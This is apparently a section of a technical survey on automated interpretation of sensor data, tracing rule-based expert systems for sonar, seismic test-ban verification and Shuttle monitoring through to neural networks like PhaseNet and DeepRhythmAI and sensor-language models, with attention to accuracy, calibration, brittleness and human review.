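The shared description also let the program make predictions, which the team called expectations. If the evidence suggested a certain class of ship, the program looked up the other sounds such a ship should make and added any that were missing to a list of open problems. It checked new data against this list before doing anything else with them, except for checks already scheduled for that moment. The program still reached most of its conclusions by working up from the data rather than from expectations. Nii and colleagues recommend relying more on expectations when the signal is weak compared with the noise, but warn that a program that does so tends to find whatever it is looking for and needs strict checks.

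The program had no formal way to measure how far its hypothesis was from the truth, so it relied on warning signs. If its expectations repeatedly failed to come true, the hypothesis was probably wrong. If it kept producing conclusions with very low weights, the analysis was stuck.

### How the program identified one ship

Nii and colleagues print part of the program's output for 4:55 a.m. on the second day of a run. By then the program had recorded a ship, Vessel-1, with one source of sound, Source-1. The source consisted of four lines in a single harmonic set. It had faded out at 2:10 and come back at 2:30.

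At 4:55 a new line segment arrived that didn't fit any existing line. The program created a new line for it, then a new harmonic set containing only that line, and then a new source, Source-5. Nothing yet connected Source-5 to any ship.

The program connected Source-1 and Source-5 using a rule that the sounds of the shaft and the propeller have a known ratio on some classes of ship. It found such a ratio between the two sources and assigned both to Vessel-1, giving the link a weight of 0.5. The ratio also helped the program identify the sources. Its best candidate for Source-5 was now the shaft of a Cherry-class ship, with a weight of 6.0, followed by the propeller of an Iris-class ship, with 5.0. Its best candidate for Source-1 was the propeller of a Cherry-class ship.

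Next, the program updated the ship's class. With evidence from Source-1 alone, Cherry had a weight of 7.2. After the program added Source-5, Cherry had 8.4, Iris 6.9, Tulip 6.2 and Poppy 4.8. It kept all four candidates because a ratio that fits one class can also fit others.

The program then listed the evidence that would settle the matter. On a Cherry-class ship, a property the team calls "dependency" should be 6 for the shaft and 5 for the propeller. The program had found the 6 but not the 5, so it added the 5 to its list of expectations. It also predicted where the ship would be at the next time step. An outside report had mentioned a Rose-class ship in the area, so the program also listed the engine sound such a ship would make.

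The program worked on all the ships at once, but analysts wanted its printed explanation to cover one ship at a time and give only the important reasons. So the team wrote further rules to pick out the important steps from the program's history and put them in an order analysts could follow.

### The program against two analysts

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, compared the program with two expert sonar analysts in three experiments between December 1976 and March 1978. The first tested whether the program could detect and classify ships in data derived from real ocean recordings. MITRE judged the program's results comparable to an expert's, at least for the restricted scene in the test. In the second experiment, which used several arrays, the program interpreted the scene over a three-hour period as well as one analyst and more thoroughly than the other.

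The third experiment tested SIAP's automatic extraction of features, a task people had done for HASP. The program's description of the ocean was again very similar to the analysts', except that it reported significantly more ships. A later experiment traced the extra ships to the front-end software that turned the raw signal into line segments. The sponsor had required the team to use this software, which another contractor had developed for a different purpose. It tended to break one broad line into several narrow ones, and the program treated some of these as separate sounds. The team largely solved the problem by adding rules that used information the program already had about a ship to decide whether neighbouring lines belonged together.

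These are good results for the 1970s, but they come from only two analysts. Nii and colleagues also quote MITRE's conclusions without giving the number of ships found, missed or misidentified. The third experiment suggests that much of HASP's success depended on the people who described the segments. When software took over that step, it smoothed away many of the clues the rules used.

Nii and colleagues concluded that the program would be more useful as an analyst's aid than as a stand-alone system. It could, for example, prompt a human operator to look at the sonogram when it couldn't resolve an ambiguity. They expected the pair to be "far more powerful than either alone". This is plausible, but MITRE's experiments compared the program with analysts and didn't test the two working together.

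### Sorting earthquakes from explosions

Seismologists faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when governments were considering a ban on all nuclear tests. Monitoring weak underground tests would require very sensitive instruments, which also pick up huge numbers of earthquakes and mine blasts. *A Knowledge-Based System to Support Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Verification* (Beall, Dashiell and colleagues, 1991) describes ESAL, an expert system that DARPA funded to work out which detections came from the same event and where the event had happened.

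Grouping detections by the event that caused them is hard because an earthquake or explosion sends out several kinds of wave, which travel through the earth by different routes and at different speeds. These waves can reach a single station over tens of minutes, while separate events may be only minutes apart. A program can't try every combination, because each detection either belongs to a given event or doesn't, so 20 detections can form more than a million groups.

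ESAL worked in two stages. In the first, it processed each station's detections separately, classifying each one as noise, a wave from a distant event, or one of two kinds of wave from a nearby event. It then went through the detections in time order. It started a new group with the first unused P wave, the fastest kind of wave, and added later detections that were consistent with it.

In the second stage, ESAL combined detections from different stations. It proposed an event, looked for other detections that fitted, and recalculated the location using them. It then removed any detections that no longer fitted the new location and searched again. The program repeated this until the group of detections stopped changing or returned to an earlier state. It kept the event if there was enough support for it. Otherwise, it broke up the group and released the detections for use elsewhere.

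Older programs usually assigned a detection to one event permanently, so an early mistake could prevent them from finding the right event later. ESAL could mark uncertain assignments as weak. It could then assign the same detection to another proposed event and choose between the two events before confirming either. This took more computing time but made it easier to find small events hidden among larger ones.

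ESAL typically processed 500 to 1,500 detections a day and found 20 to 100 events. Between November 1, 1990 and January 11, 1991, it turned 64,572 detections into a list of 3,889 events, or about 54 events a day. About half the detections generally did not become part of any event, because they were noise or came from signals too weak for several stations to pick up.

An analyst reviewed every event and corrected it where necessary. Beall and colleagues didn't expect ESAL to do as well as the analysts, who could see the original waveforms as well as maps and satellite photographs. ESAL had only a list of features for each detection, such as its arrival time, direction and strength. The corrections showed that analysts were using information in the waveforms that the features left out. (Analysts still review the results of the later test-ban monitoring software, as described in "What human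 analysts add".)

ESAL also stored an audit trail of its main decisions. The developers were building a second program to compare this trail with the analysts' corrections and find which rules had caused the mistakes. People would still have to change the rules by hand.

Beall and colleagues don't report how many events the analysts had to correct. *A Seismic Event Analyzer for Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Verification*, by Mason, Johnson and colleagues, gives some figures for SEA, a smaller system that interpreted data from a single group of 25 seismic sensors in Norway. They ran it almost continuously for five days, and it received 84 detections, of which 31 were false alarms. SEA interpreted 46 of the other 53 acceptably, a success rate of about 87 percent. It interpreted five unacceptably and missed two weak signals from distant events. But the project's own expert judged the results, and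 the success rate leaves out any events missed by the detector that supplied SEA's data.

SEA handled uncertainty by keeping several interpretations of an event and looking for contradictions, instead of using weights as HASP did. For example, a type of wave called Pn must travel faster than about 6 kilometres a second. If SEA assumed a wave was Pn and then measured a lower speed, it rejected the assumption and every conclusion that depended on it. More than one interpretation could survive, which Mason and colleagues attributed to having too few rules to reject the wrong ones. The analyst made the final decision.

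### Watching the Space Shuttle

At NASA's Mission Control in Houston, flight controllers monitored thousands of readings from each Space Shuttle. The mainframe computer displayed the readings mostly as text, and the controllers had to work out what they meant. *Real-time data acquisition at mission control* describes a screen with 250 readings from the communications system alone. When controllers needed further calculations, they sometimes read numbers off one screen and typed them into a personal computer.

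NASA wanted to fly more missions without hiring many more controllers. It was also about to lose expertise, because about half its staff were veterans of the Apollo moon programme within five years of retirement. The other half were under 35 and had worked only on the Shuttle. Expert systems seemed to offer a way to keep some of the veterans' knowledge. *Advanced Automation in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Heindel, Rasmussen and McFarland, 1991) dates the project to 1987 and credits much of its success to controllers and software engineers working in one team.

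The first two systems monitored the Shuttle's communications and main engines. Muratore, Heindel and colleagues (1989) report in *Space Shuttle telemetry monitoring by expert systems in mission control* that controllers began using them on the flight of Discovery in September 1988. NASA later added others, including a display that calculated whether crosswinds at a landing site were within limits.

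Some of the rules were very simple, such as those for the small jets that steered the Shuttle in space. If the computer had commanded a jet to fire but its chamber pressure was low, the jet had failed off. If the pressure was high without a command, the jet had failed on. Even these rules could go wrong if the command and pressure readings came from different moments. When a jet fired normally, a new command reading combined with an old pressure reading looked exactly like a failure. The engineers therefore had to group all the readings from each second before passing them to the rules.

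The communications system had about 500 rules, too many for the computers of the time to check every second. About 100 were enough to detect a problem, and the program checked the others only after one of these had found something. This made the program slower when there was a fault, but in tests it still finished every cycle within two to three seconds, and controllers didn't notice the delay.

On at least two missions, controllers watching the new displays spotted faults before anyone using the old ones. One fault was in the Shuttle's antennas and the other in a machine for sending text and pictures to the crew. The new system also displayed data three to four seconds sooner than the mainframe because the data passed through fewer computers, so the extra speed isn't evidence that the rules were good. These results suggest the systems were useful, but they don't show how many faults the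 rules missed or how often the rules raised false alarms.

NASA's engineers wrote that they aimed to support the operators, not eliminate them, and the Flight Director still had the final say on flight decisions. At first the new displays ran beside the old ones, so that a fault in the new software couldn't affect the mainframe. After testing on flights and in simulations, NASA completely replaced three of the old displays. It also planned to cut the communications team from four controllers to three in 1990 by automating much of the work of the controller who looked after the flight recorders. The software for that job would initially be unable to send commands to the Shuttle.

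### Why the programs became advisers

The idea of using computers to help people make decisions is older than most of these systems. Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton set it out in 1971 in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, an article about business managers. They called a decision structured if someone could write down a procedure for making it, as with reordering stock, and unstructured if it depended on judgement. Many decisions are a mix of the two. Gorry and Scott Morton proposed that computers make the structured decisions and that "decision support systems" help managers with the rest.

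The same distinction fits sensor data fairly well. A program can check whether the pressure in a jet is low, but deciding whether to end a mission early depends on the crew, the remaining equipment and what the mission still has to achieve. Rules can cover some of that decision, but probably not all of it.

There were also more practical reasons to keep a person involved. ESAL and SEA made mistakes that analysts could correct, and the analysts had evidence the programs lacked. In Mission Control, a wrong decision could kill the crew, and managers were reluctant to rely on new technology before it was proven. Proving it meant running the program for a long time beside people already doing the job.

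Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, criticises a common design for advisory programs, in which the program prompts the user for data, then works out and presents an answer. Designers judge the program by how often its answers are right. The user only collects data for the machine and rejects its bad answers.

Woods argues that people are badly placed to do the second job. They are responsible for the outcome, but in practice they can only accept the answer or reject it. If overruling the machine and being wrong would cost them too much, they may always accept. If they don't trust it, they may always reject it and get no benefit from it. To check an answer properly, they may have to solve the whole problem again themselves, and they can lose the skill to do so if the machine normally does the work. ("What happens to people who supervise automated systems" covers the evidence on this.)

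He preferred programs that help people reach their own decisions. Such a program might point out a side effect of the user's plan, remind them of relevant data, or show the data in a form that makes the problem easier to see. He compared this with Alty and Coombs's studies of people asking computer specialists for help. In the less successful conversations, the specialist asked for some facts, thought about them and announced a solution, which often solved the wrong problem. In the better ones, the two worked out together what the problem was.

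One of NASA's displays was close to what Woods had in mind. Controllers used to work out the position of the Shuttle's robot arm from the angles of its joints. The new display used the same angles to draw a moving picture of the arm, which made it easier to see whether the arm was about to hit something. The display made no recommendations for controllers to accept or reject.

### When the machine's plan failed

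Woods's 1985 article presents an argument and reports no experiment. *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) reports a study of technicians who used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system chose the tests and gave the instructions, and the technicians were supposed to carry them out and report the results.

The work often departed from this plan. Some instructions were too vague to follow unless the technician knew their purpose. Technicians also made mistakes that they had to undo, and the rules did not cover some faults. To recover from these problems, a technician had to understand the equipment and have some idea of what the system was checking. Technicians who took an active part could do this, while those who simply followed instructions were more likely to end up following the wrong line of diagnosis. The system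 worked well only when technicians had expertise that the job the designers gave them did not seem to require.

This supports Woods's criticism, though it doesn't show that every expert system has the same problem. The technicians were repairing equipment one step at a time, whereas an analyst reviewing ESAL's results received a finished list of events. The analyst could look at the waveforms and correct part of an answer without rejecting all of it. How much independent evidence a person has probably matters as much as whether the program offers an answer.

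### Brittle rules and the cost of maintaining them

Engineers call an expert system brittle if it works well in the situations its rules cover but fails badly outside them. A human expert who meets something unfamiliar can often reason from general knowledge or at least notice that something is odd. An expert system can do neither unless someone has programmed it to. It may fail without warning, since a rule still produces a conclusion whenever its conditions are met.

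SIAP's rules had worked on line segments that people described. When the new front end broke up the lines, the same rules produced ships that weren't there. A human analyst would probably have noticed that several narrow lines next to each other looked like a single broad one.

NASA's engineers found that brief interference could change a switch reading from off to on, so they passed a change along only after it had lasted a set number of seconds. This worked well in practice, but it also hid any flickering faster than the set time, which can itself be a sign of a fault.

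Adding more rules reduces brittleness, but each one takes work. The HASP team spent its first year mainly on understanding the signals, the ships and the reasoning involved. Its main expert was a recently retired military officer, and Nii and colleagues thank him and the other experts for the "frustrating and time-consuming" job of being questioned about what they knew. They add that the program went on to outperform these experts, a stronger conclusion than MITRE reached about its two analysts. ESAL had two full-time developers and the part-time help of up to four seismologists. It took about two years from detailed design to continuous operation and ended up with 250 rules, supported by more than 48,000 lines of conventional code.

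An expert system still needs work after it is finished, because sensors and conditions change. ESAL's developers released a new version roughly every three months and reran stored data to check that each version still gave acceptable results. Such testing is necessary because rules share data and conclusions, so a new rule that fixes one mistake can trigger another rule in a case that the system used to get right.

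Good design can reduce the work these systems require. ESAL's developers kept numerical limits separate from the rules, so that seismologists could change more than 200 settings without programming. In late 1990, they took less than a month to adapt it to data it had never processed. NASA gave controllers a tool for writing their own checks, even if they had little programming experience. Hughes and Luczak's *The Generic Spacecraft* describes a general tool for building expert systems to monitor satellites, so that each control centre wouldn't have to start from nothing. These tools make it easier to write down what experts know, but somebody still has to discover which rule is missing, often after its absence has caused a mistake.

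### What survives

Monitoring software still uses written rules, though often for narrower jobs than HASP's, such as picking out recordings for the Swedish analysts or suppressing irrelevant alarms. An engineer can read such a rule, understand why it produced an alarm and change it in a few minutes, but this is much harder when several hundred rules affect each other.

Some of the larger tools are still sold too. In 1989 and 1990, NASA tested a commercial program called G2 on the Shuttle's flight recorders and on the probes that measured its airspeed during descent. IgniteTech, which now sells G2, advertises it for monitoring satellites and says it can control space experiments without human intervention. The marketing material gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well this rule-based monitoring works.

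Rules are least useful where the experts can't say exactly what they see. HASP's developers could write down that a shaft and a propeller have a certain ratio, but they left people to pick the lines out of a noisy sonogram. ESAL's analysts also saw things in a waveform that weren't on the system's list of features. Neural networks can learn such features from examples, without anyone describing them first ("Neural networks that read sensor data").

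## Neural networks that read sensor data

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. People collect recordings and label them, and a training procedure changes the weights until the network's answers mostly match the labels. HASP's developers took a long time to get experts to explain how they recognised signals. Training a network doesn't require that explanation, but experts still have to recognise the signals, often many thousands of times, to supply the labels.

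### Mines and rocks

In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terry Sejnowski trained a small network to distinguish the sonar echoes of a metal cylinder, which stood in for a mine, from those of rocks of roughly the same shape. Their dataset, *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, contains 111 echoes from the cylinder and 97 from rocks, recorded at a range of angles. Each echo consists of 60 numbers, each giving the energy in one frequency band.

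The network had 60 inputs, a middle layer of up to 24 "hidden" units, and two outputs, one for the cylinder and one for the rock. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by its weights $w_{ji}$, adds the results and a constant $b_j$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$h_j = \sigma\left(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\right)$$

The weights started as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3, so the first answers were guesses. To train such a network, a program feeds it an echo, compares the outputs with the correct label and measures the error *E*. The program then works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

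$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Gorman and Sejnowski used a slight variation on this formula and went through the training echoes 300 times. The later networks in this section learn in much the same way, with more weights and more examples.

With 12 hidden units, the network correctly classified 99.8 percent of the training echoes but only 84.7 percent of new ones. The second figure matters more because a network with enough weights can more or less memorise its training examples. Without hidden units, the network classified 77.1 percent of new echoes correctly. A much simpler method, which gives each new echo the label of the most similar training echo, reached 82.7 percent.

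The results varied a lot depending on which echoes went into the training set. Gorman and Sejnowski suspected that some test echoes came from angles that were rare in training, so they divided the data again to balance the two sets. The score rose to 90.4 percent, even though the network trained on 104 echoes instead of 192.

Three trained listeners each judged 100 of the echoes and got between 88 and 97 percent right. The best network scored near the bottom of that range. The listeners may have had an advantage because they heard the raw sound, which contains information that the 60 numbers leave out. Gorman and Sejnowski also found that the hidden units responded to features similar to those the listeners reported using.

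### What replaces the features and rules

People had still chosen the 60 frequency bands, but later networks usually learn their own features from readings that are close to raw. One example that seismologists use widely is PhaseNet, which Zhu and Beroza introduced in 2019. It takes ground movement measured in three directions and marks when P waves and the slower S waves arrive.

PhaseNet is a convolutional network, which means that its layers consist of filters. A filter is a short row of weights that slides along the waveform. At each position *t* the network multiplies the weights by the readings beneath them and adds up the results:

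$$a_t = \sum_{k} w_k\,x_{t+k}$$

A filter's weighted sum is large where the waveform resembles the filter. For example, a filter with the weights −1 and +1 gives zero on a flat trace and a large number where the trace jumps. The next layer applies filters to the outputs of the first, so it can respond to combinations, such as a jump followed by a decaying wobble. After several layers, a unit can respond to a pattern many seconds long.

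An engineer chooses the number of filters and how they connect, but training sets their weights. The early layers do the job of HASP's hand-described line segments, and the later layers do roughly the job of the rules that combined those segments into sources and ships. No sharp boundary separates the early layers from the later ones, and nobody has to name the intermediate patterns.

For each instant, PhaseNet produces three scores, for a P wave, an S wave and noise. Training pushes these scores towards labels made from analysts' picks (a pick is a judgement of when a wave arrived). Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS*, give the error that training reduces. At each instant it comes to

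$$E = -\left(y_P \ln p_P + y_S \ln p_S + y_N \ln p_N\right)$$

where each *p* is the network's score for a P wave, an S wave or noise, and each *y* is the matching label. Training reduces the total over all instants. If the label is definitely P, a P score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the error and a score of 0.1 adds 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore cost much more than hesitant ones.

### What the score means

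A score of 0.9 looks like a 90 percent chance, but it may not be one. The last layer of a typical network produces one raw number *z* for each class, and a formula called softmax turns these into shares that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Raw numbers of 4, 1 and 1 for P, S and noise give P a score of 0.91. If all three double, the score rises to 0.995, although the ranking stays the same. Once a network gets all its training examples right, training can go on reducing the error just by making the raw numbers larger, which pushes the top scores closer to 1 without making the network more accurate. Networks can easily reach this point. Gorman and Sejnowski's network with 24 hidden units got every training echo right and 89 percent of the new ones.

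Engineers call a network's scores calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the cases that score 0.9 are real. Even calibrated scores can become badly wrong if the base rate changes. Suppose half the training examples contain an event, and a score of 0.9 is correct for that mixture. The odds are then nine to one in favour of an event. If only one recording in 1,000 contains an event when the network goes into service, the same evidence makes the odds 9 to 999, a probability of slightly less than 1 percent. Engineers can correct for this by rescaling the scores, but only if they know the new base rate and the signals themselves look the same as before.

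The shares also add up to one for any input. Without a separate check, a network's output can't show that a signal resembles nothing in its training data. The network still divides the whole score among the classes it has, and one of them may get a large share.

In practice people turn the score into a decision by choosing a threshold, with the same trade-off as any alarm limit. (Using the score to decide which cases a person should see is the subject of "Sending only the uncertain cases to a person".)

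### Two weeks of heartbeats

One of the largest tests of neural networks against working professionals used heart recordings. Patients with palpitations or fainting often wear a portable recorder for days or weeks. A technician normally reviews the recording, corrects the software's heartbeat labels, and selects episodes for a physician's report. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, tested replacing the technician with a network called DeepRhythmAI.

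The study used recordings from 14,606 US patients, monitored between 2016 and 2019 for an average of 14 days each. A total of 167 certified technicians had already analysed the recordings as part of ordinary care. DeepRhythmAI then analysed the same 211,010 days of data, none of which had been used to train it.

DeepRhythmAI combines several networks. One finds the heartbeats and marks unreadable stretches. Three others classify each beat using a long stretch of the recording, three more use the fine detail of its shape, and the program averages the results. Another network specialises in long pauses, and a fixed rule lets it override the average when the gap between beats exceeds two seconds. The developers first trained the main parts on 1.7 million five-minute strips and then refined them on about 60,000 shorter ones.

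To judge which reports were correct, Johnson and colleagues drew a random sample of 5,235 strips, each 34 seconds long, containing rhythms that the network, the technicians or both had reported. Seventeen panels of three, mostly cardiologists, labelled every beat. The panel members first worked alone and then settled their disagreements together, without knowing which reports came from the network and which from the technicians.

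The main comparison covered five kinds of dangerous rhythm. The network's sensitivity was 98.6 percent, against 80.3 percent for the technicians. Per 1,000 patients, the network missed 3.2 diagnoses and the technicians missed 44.3, about 14 times as many. A diagnosis counted as missed only if every episode of that rhythm in the recording went unreported. Johnson and colleagues argue that this measure is the one that matters to patients, because they will get the right diagnosis even if the report lists only some of the episodes.

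The network also raised more false alarms, 12 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 5. That works out at about one in every six 14-day recordings for the network and one in every 14 for the technicians. (This count doesn't treat it as an error if one dangerous rhythm was mistaken for another. Counted the same way, the misses fall to 2.3 and 39.4 per 1,000 patients, a ratio of 17.)

| Rhythm | Sensitivity: network | Sensitivity: technicians | Share of reports that are real: network | Share of reports that are real: technicians |
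|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Other fast rhythm from the upper heart, 30 seconds or more | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| Complete heart block | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |

The drawback is clearest for ventricular tachycardia. Per 1,000 patients, the network found 6.6 real cases and reported 17.7 false ones, while the technicians found 4.6 and reported 2.2. The network thus added about eight false reports for each additional real case. It correctly ruled out the condition in 98.2 percent of the patients who didn't have it, but fewer than one patient in 100 had it, so most of the network's positive reports were false. Many cardiologists would probably accept that tradeoff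 because the rhythm is so dangerous, but the study didn't measure how long they would take to reject the false reports or whether they would also reject some real ones.

### How far the heart study can be trusted

The difference is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it, but both true sensitivities may be lower than the table shows. The sample could include only rhythms that the network or the technicians reported, so it left out any arrhythmia that both missed. Johnson and colleagues point out that this wouldn't change which of the two did better.

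The technicians also worked with an older program that used hand-designed features. That program may have caused some of their misses, and technicians with better software might have done better. On the other hand, the technicians had each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, which the network did not receive.

Medicalgorithmics, the Polish company behind DeepRhythmAI, also makes the recorder, and it supplied the study's data curation and statistical analysis. The company employs three of the authors and paid consulting fees to the lead author, Linda Johnson, after she had designed the study. The steering committee included no company employees. The network is proprietary, so other researchers can't freely inspect it, and Johnson and colleagues warn that it may perform differently on signals from other recorders.

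The title of Lund University's press release, *AI is better than humans at analysing long-term ECG recordings*, is broader than the results support. The study compared the network with technicians, and cardiologists supplied the correct answers, so it couldn't have shown that the network was better than cardiologists. According to Lund University, the researchers didn't intend it to.

In the arrangement they propose, a physician still reviews the findings and makes the diagnosis, but sees only the episodes the network has selected. As with any alarm that a person checks, the physician can't recover what the network left out, and no one else looks at the rest of the recording. In a post about the study, Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues explain that they chose to keep misses as few as possible because a miss may never come to light, while the cardiologist can correct a false alarm.

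### 4.3 billion arrivals

Seismologists have run a network over whole archives with no one reviewing the individual results. For *A global-scale database of seismic phases from cloud-based picking at petabyte scale*, Ni, Denolle and colleagues (2025) applied PhaseNet to recordings made at 47,354 stations between January 2002 and March 2025. They split the work into about 145,000 jobs and ran up to 1,500 at once on rented computers. The processing took less than three days and produced 4.3 billion picks, 2.8 billion of P waves and 1.5 billion of S waves. A person making one pick every ten seconds without stopping would need more than 1,300 years to make that many.

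Much of the output reflects real earthquakes. At a station in New Zealand, the daily number of picks jumped after the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake in 2016, then declined for more than 1,000 days in the pattern typical of aftershocks. But the counts at some stations, including ones in Alaska and at the South Pole, rise and fall with the seasons. Ni and colleagues link this to background noise, which changes how many weak signals the network can detect. Someone reading the raw counts could therefore mistake a seasonal drop in noise for an increase in earthquakes.

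Ni and colleagues set the score threshold at 0.2, which lets in many doubtful picks. A later program is meant to filter these by checking which picks from different stations fit a single earthquake, as ESAL did with rules. They assume that a quarter of the picks will be matched to an earthquake and that a typical small earthquake produces 20 picks. They therefore estimate that the database contains more than 54 million earthquakes, compared with about 4 million in the main US catalogue.

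The estimate is rough. The figure of 20 refers to P waves, but the calculation appears to include S waves as well. With P waves alone, the estimate would be 35 million, still far more than in any catalogue people have compiled. Neither figure is a count of earthquakes that have been located.

### Distant earthquakes and other changed conditions

Ni and colleagues applied a version of PhaseNet trained on Italian recordings to data from around the world. Whether a network still works on new signals depends on how much they differ from its training data. Waves from a distant earthquake have lost most of their high frequencies by the time they arrive, and they often build up more gradually than waves from a nearby one.

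Ma and colleagues tested PhaseNet on P waves from earthquakes roughly 3,300 to 10,500 kilometres away. They collected 1.6 million recordings, each with one arrival that an analyst had picked, from a network of more than 400 seismometers that moved across the United States. A PhaseNet pick counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5 and fell within a tenth of a second of the analyst's.

| Version of PhaseNet | Share of analysts' picks found | Share of its picks that were correct |
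|---|---|---|
| Trained on earthquakes in northern California | 4.1% | 60.3% |
| Same network, retrained on distant earthquakes | 34.5% | 40.3% |
| Network about 120 times larger, trained on distant earthquakes | 42.5% | 46.6% |

The Californian version missed about 24 of every 25 arrivals. These misses were not apparent from the output, where a missed arrival looks the same as a quiet trace. Retraining helped a great deal, but the network still missed most arrivals by this standard. Making the network 120 times larger added eight percentage points and cut its speed on a graphics processor by 87 percent.

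These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. A tenth of a second is a strict limit for waves that build up slowly, so some of the picks counted as wrong may have marked the right wave a little early or late. The recordings also contained only one of the three directions of movement, so Ma and colleagues filled the other two inputs with zeros. The Californian version may have failed partly because of these empty inputs, not only because the earthquakes were far away. On the other hand, every test recording contained an arrival, so the test couldn't measure how often the networks would pick a wave where there was none, which matters a lot in an archive that is mostly noise.

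The retrained network's scores are also hard to interpret as probabilities. If they were probabilities, at least half of the picks scoring 0.5 or more should have been correct, but only 40 percent were. The strict time limit may explain some of that gap.

A different network that had learned from earthquakes in Taiwan performed no worse on recordings from southern California, according to an abstract in the US National Science Foundation's public repository. But another abstract there reports that researchers studying deep earthquakes near Tonga built a new version of PhaseNet for seismometers on the sea floor, where currents disturb the signal at certain frequencies. The new version picked S waves much better than the original and helped the researchers find more than ten times as many earthquakes as people had catalogued by hand.

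Networks can therefore be as brittle as SIAP's rules. To repair one, engineers need labelled examples from the new conditions, but they don't have to find and rewrite a faulty rule. Ma and colleagues had 1.6 million examples because analysts had spent years picking arrivals. A plant that installs a new kind of pump has none, and if the pump is reliable, it may take years to record enough faults. The plant's engineers also have to notice that the old network has stopped working, which is difficult if no one checks the readings that don't raise an alarm.

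### Models that put sensor data into words

DeepRhythmAI and PhaseNet can only choose from a fixed list of labels. Since about 2024, researchers have been connecting sensor data to language models so that people can ask questions about a recording or get a description of it. Typing the readings into a general chatbot works badly. According to *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025), one day of wristband data comes to more than 200,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes.

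SensorLM, which comes mainly from Google, learned from 59.7 million hours of wristband data from more than 103,000 people. Nobody had described these recordings, so a program wrote captions from templates. Some captions gave averages, some described rises and falls, and some stated what the wearer had been doing, as in "Observed Outdoor Bike activity from minute 550 to 561". One part of the model turns a recording into a list of numbers *s*, and another turns a caption into a list *v*. Training makes the lists similar when recording and caption belong together and different when they don't. For a batch of *N* pairs, the error in matching recordings to captions is

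$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(s_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\text{sim}(s_i,v_j)/\tau)}$$

where sim measures similarity and $\tau$ controls how strictly training treats near misses. The model also practises writing the caption itself. Afterwards it can recognise an activity by comparing the recording with the activity's name, without further training for that task.

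Zhang and colleagues tested SensorLM on 20 activities. It correctly ranked a recording of one activity above a recording of another about 84 percent of the time, but it named the activity correctly only 31 percent of the time, averaged over the activities. Guessing would give 5 percent, and the general language model Gemini 2.0 scored 7 percent. SensorLM found the right caption 98 percent of the time among 5,000 options, perhaps because the captions contain exact times that make them easy to tell apart. The captions it writes can be partly wrong, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using it for diagnosis.

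*OpenTSLM* (2025) describes models that answer questions about medical recordings and give reasons. They cut a signal into short patches, convert each patch into numbers that a language model can process, and combine these with the text of the question. The best versions identified the stage of sleep from brain waves 81 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for a language model trained on the same readings as text. The scores for recognising activities from movement were closer, at 71 and 67 percent. The most accurate version on questions about heart traces got 46 percent right.

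Later models have improved on both. In *Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining*, Chen, Pillai and colleagues (2026) note that earlier designs often assume a fixed set of sensors and a fixed sampling rate, and they built a model that doesn't. They report that it answered questions more accurately than OpenTSLM and SensorLM models of about the same size on all four benchmarks. *TimeCap* (2026) returns to written rules, using them to produce training captions. OpenTSLM did better with these captions than with labels alone in 29 of 32 tests.

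General models have also become better at such work, partly because they can write and run their own analysis code. *TimeSage-MT* (2026) tested six of the leading models of early 2026 on 240 tasks in which a user asks a series of questions about time-series data. The models scored between 35 and 40 out of 100, and did worse on tasks that required longer conversations. Their errors came more often from misreading basic properties of the data or choosing unsuitable settings for the analysis than from running the code. Newer models may well score higher, but *Lotus* (October 2026) still describes reasoning directly over numerical signals as difficult.

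### Explanations and what they are worth

HASP could list the rules behind a conclusion, but the standard version of PhaseNet has about 268,000 weights, and a seismologist would learn nothing useful from reading them about why it missed an earthquake. Researchers can measure which parts of a signal most affect a network's score, but this doesn't explain why the network might have classified a loose cable as a bad bearing.

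When a model explains its answer in words, the explanation is another output, which can be wrong independently of the answer. Five cardiologists reviewed 84 of OpenTSLM's explanations of heart traces, with at least two reading each one. They found the interpretation correct or partly correct in 93 percent of cases. They were less positive about whether the model had identified the right features in the trace (66 percent) and about its reasoning (63 percent). The same version of the model answered fewer than half of the test questions correctly. A reader could easily accept a wrong answer because its explanation is partly right.

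The way OpenTSLM learned to explain adds to this concern. Its developers gave GPT-4o, an older general model, a plot of each recording together with the correct answer, and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. GPT-4o did poorly when it had to read such plots without the answer. OpenTSLM therefore learned from explanations written to support known answers, and *OpenTSLM* acknowledges that better data would probably produce better explanations. *TimeSRL* (2026) describes plausible explanations with little basis in the signal as a common problem in language models that read sensor data. *TRACE-TS* (2026) tries to tie each explanation to identifiable parts of the recording, which would at least give a person something to check.

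### Which arguments for human readers are weaker now

The claim that trained people interpret signals more accurately than machines is much harder to defend for patterns that experts have labelled many times. The technicians in the heart study were certified, had software to help them and reviewed the whole recording, but they still missed far more than the network did. The gap also seemed to widen with longer recordings. Technicians had about 8 times as many misses as the network over one or two days and 18 times as many over eight days or more, although the estimate for short recordings is imprecise. This fits the argument that people tire and lose track when there is too much to read.

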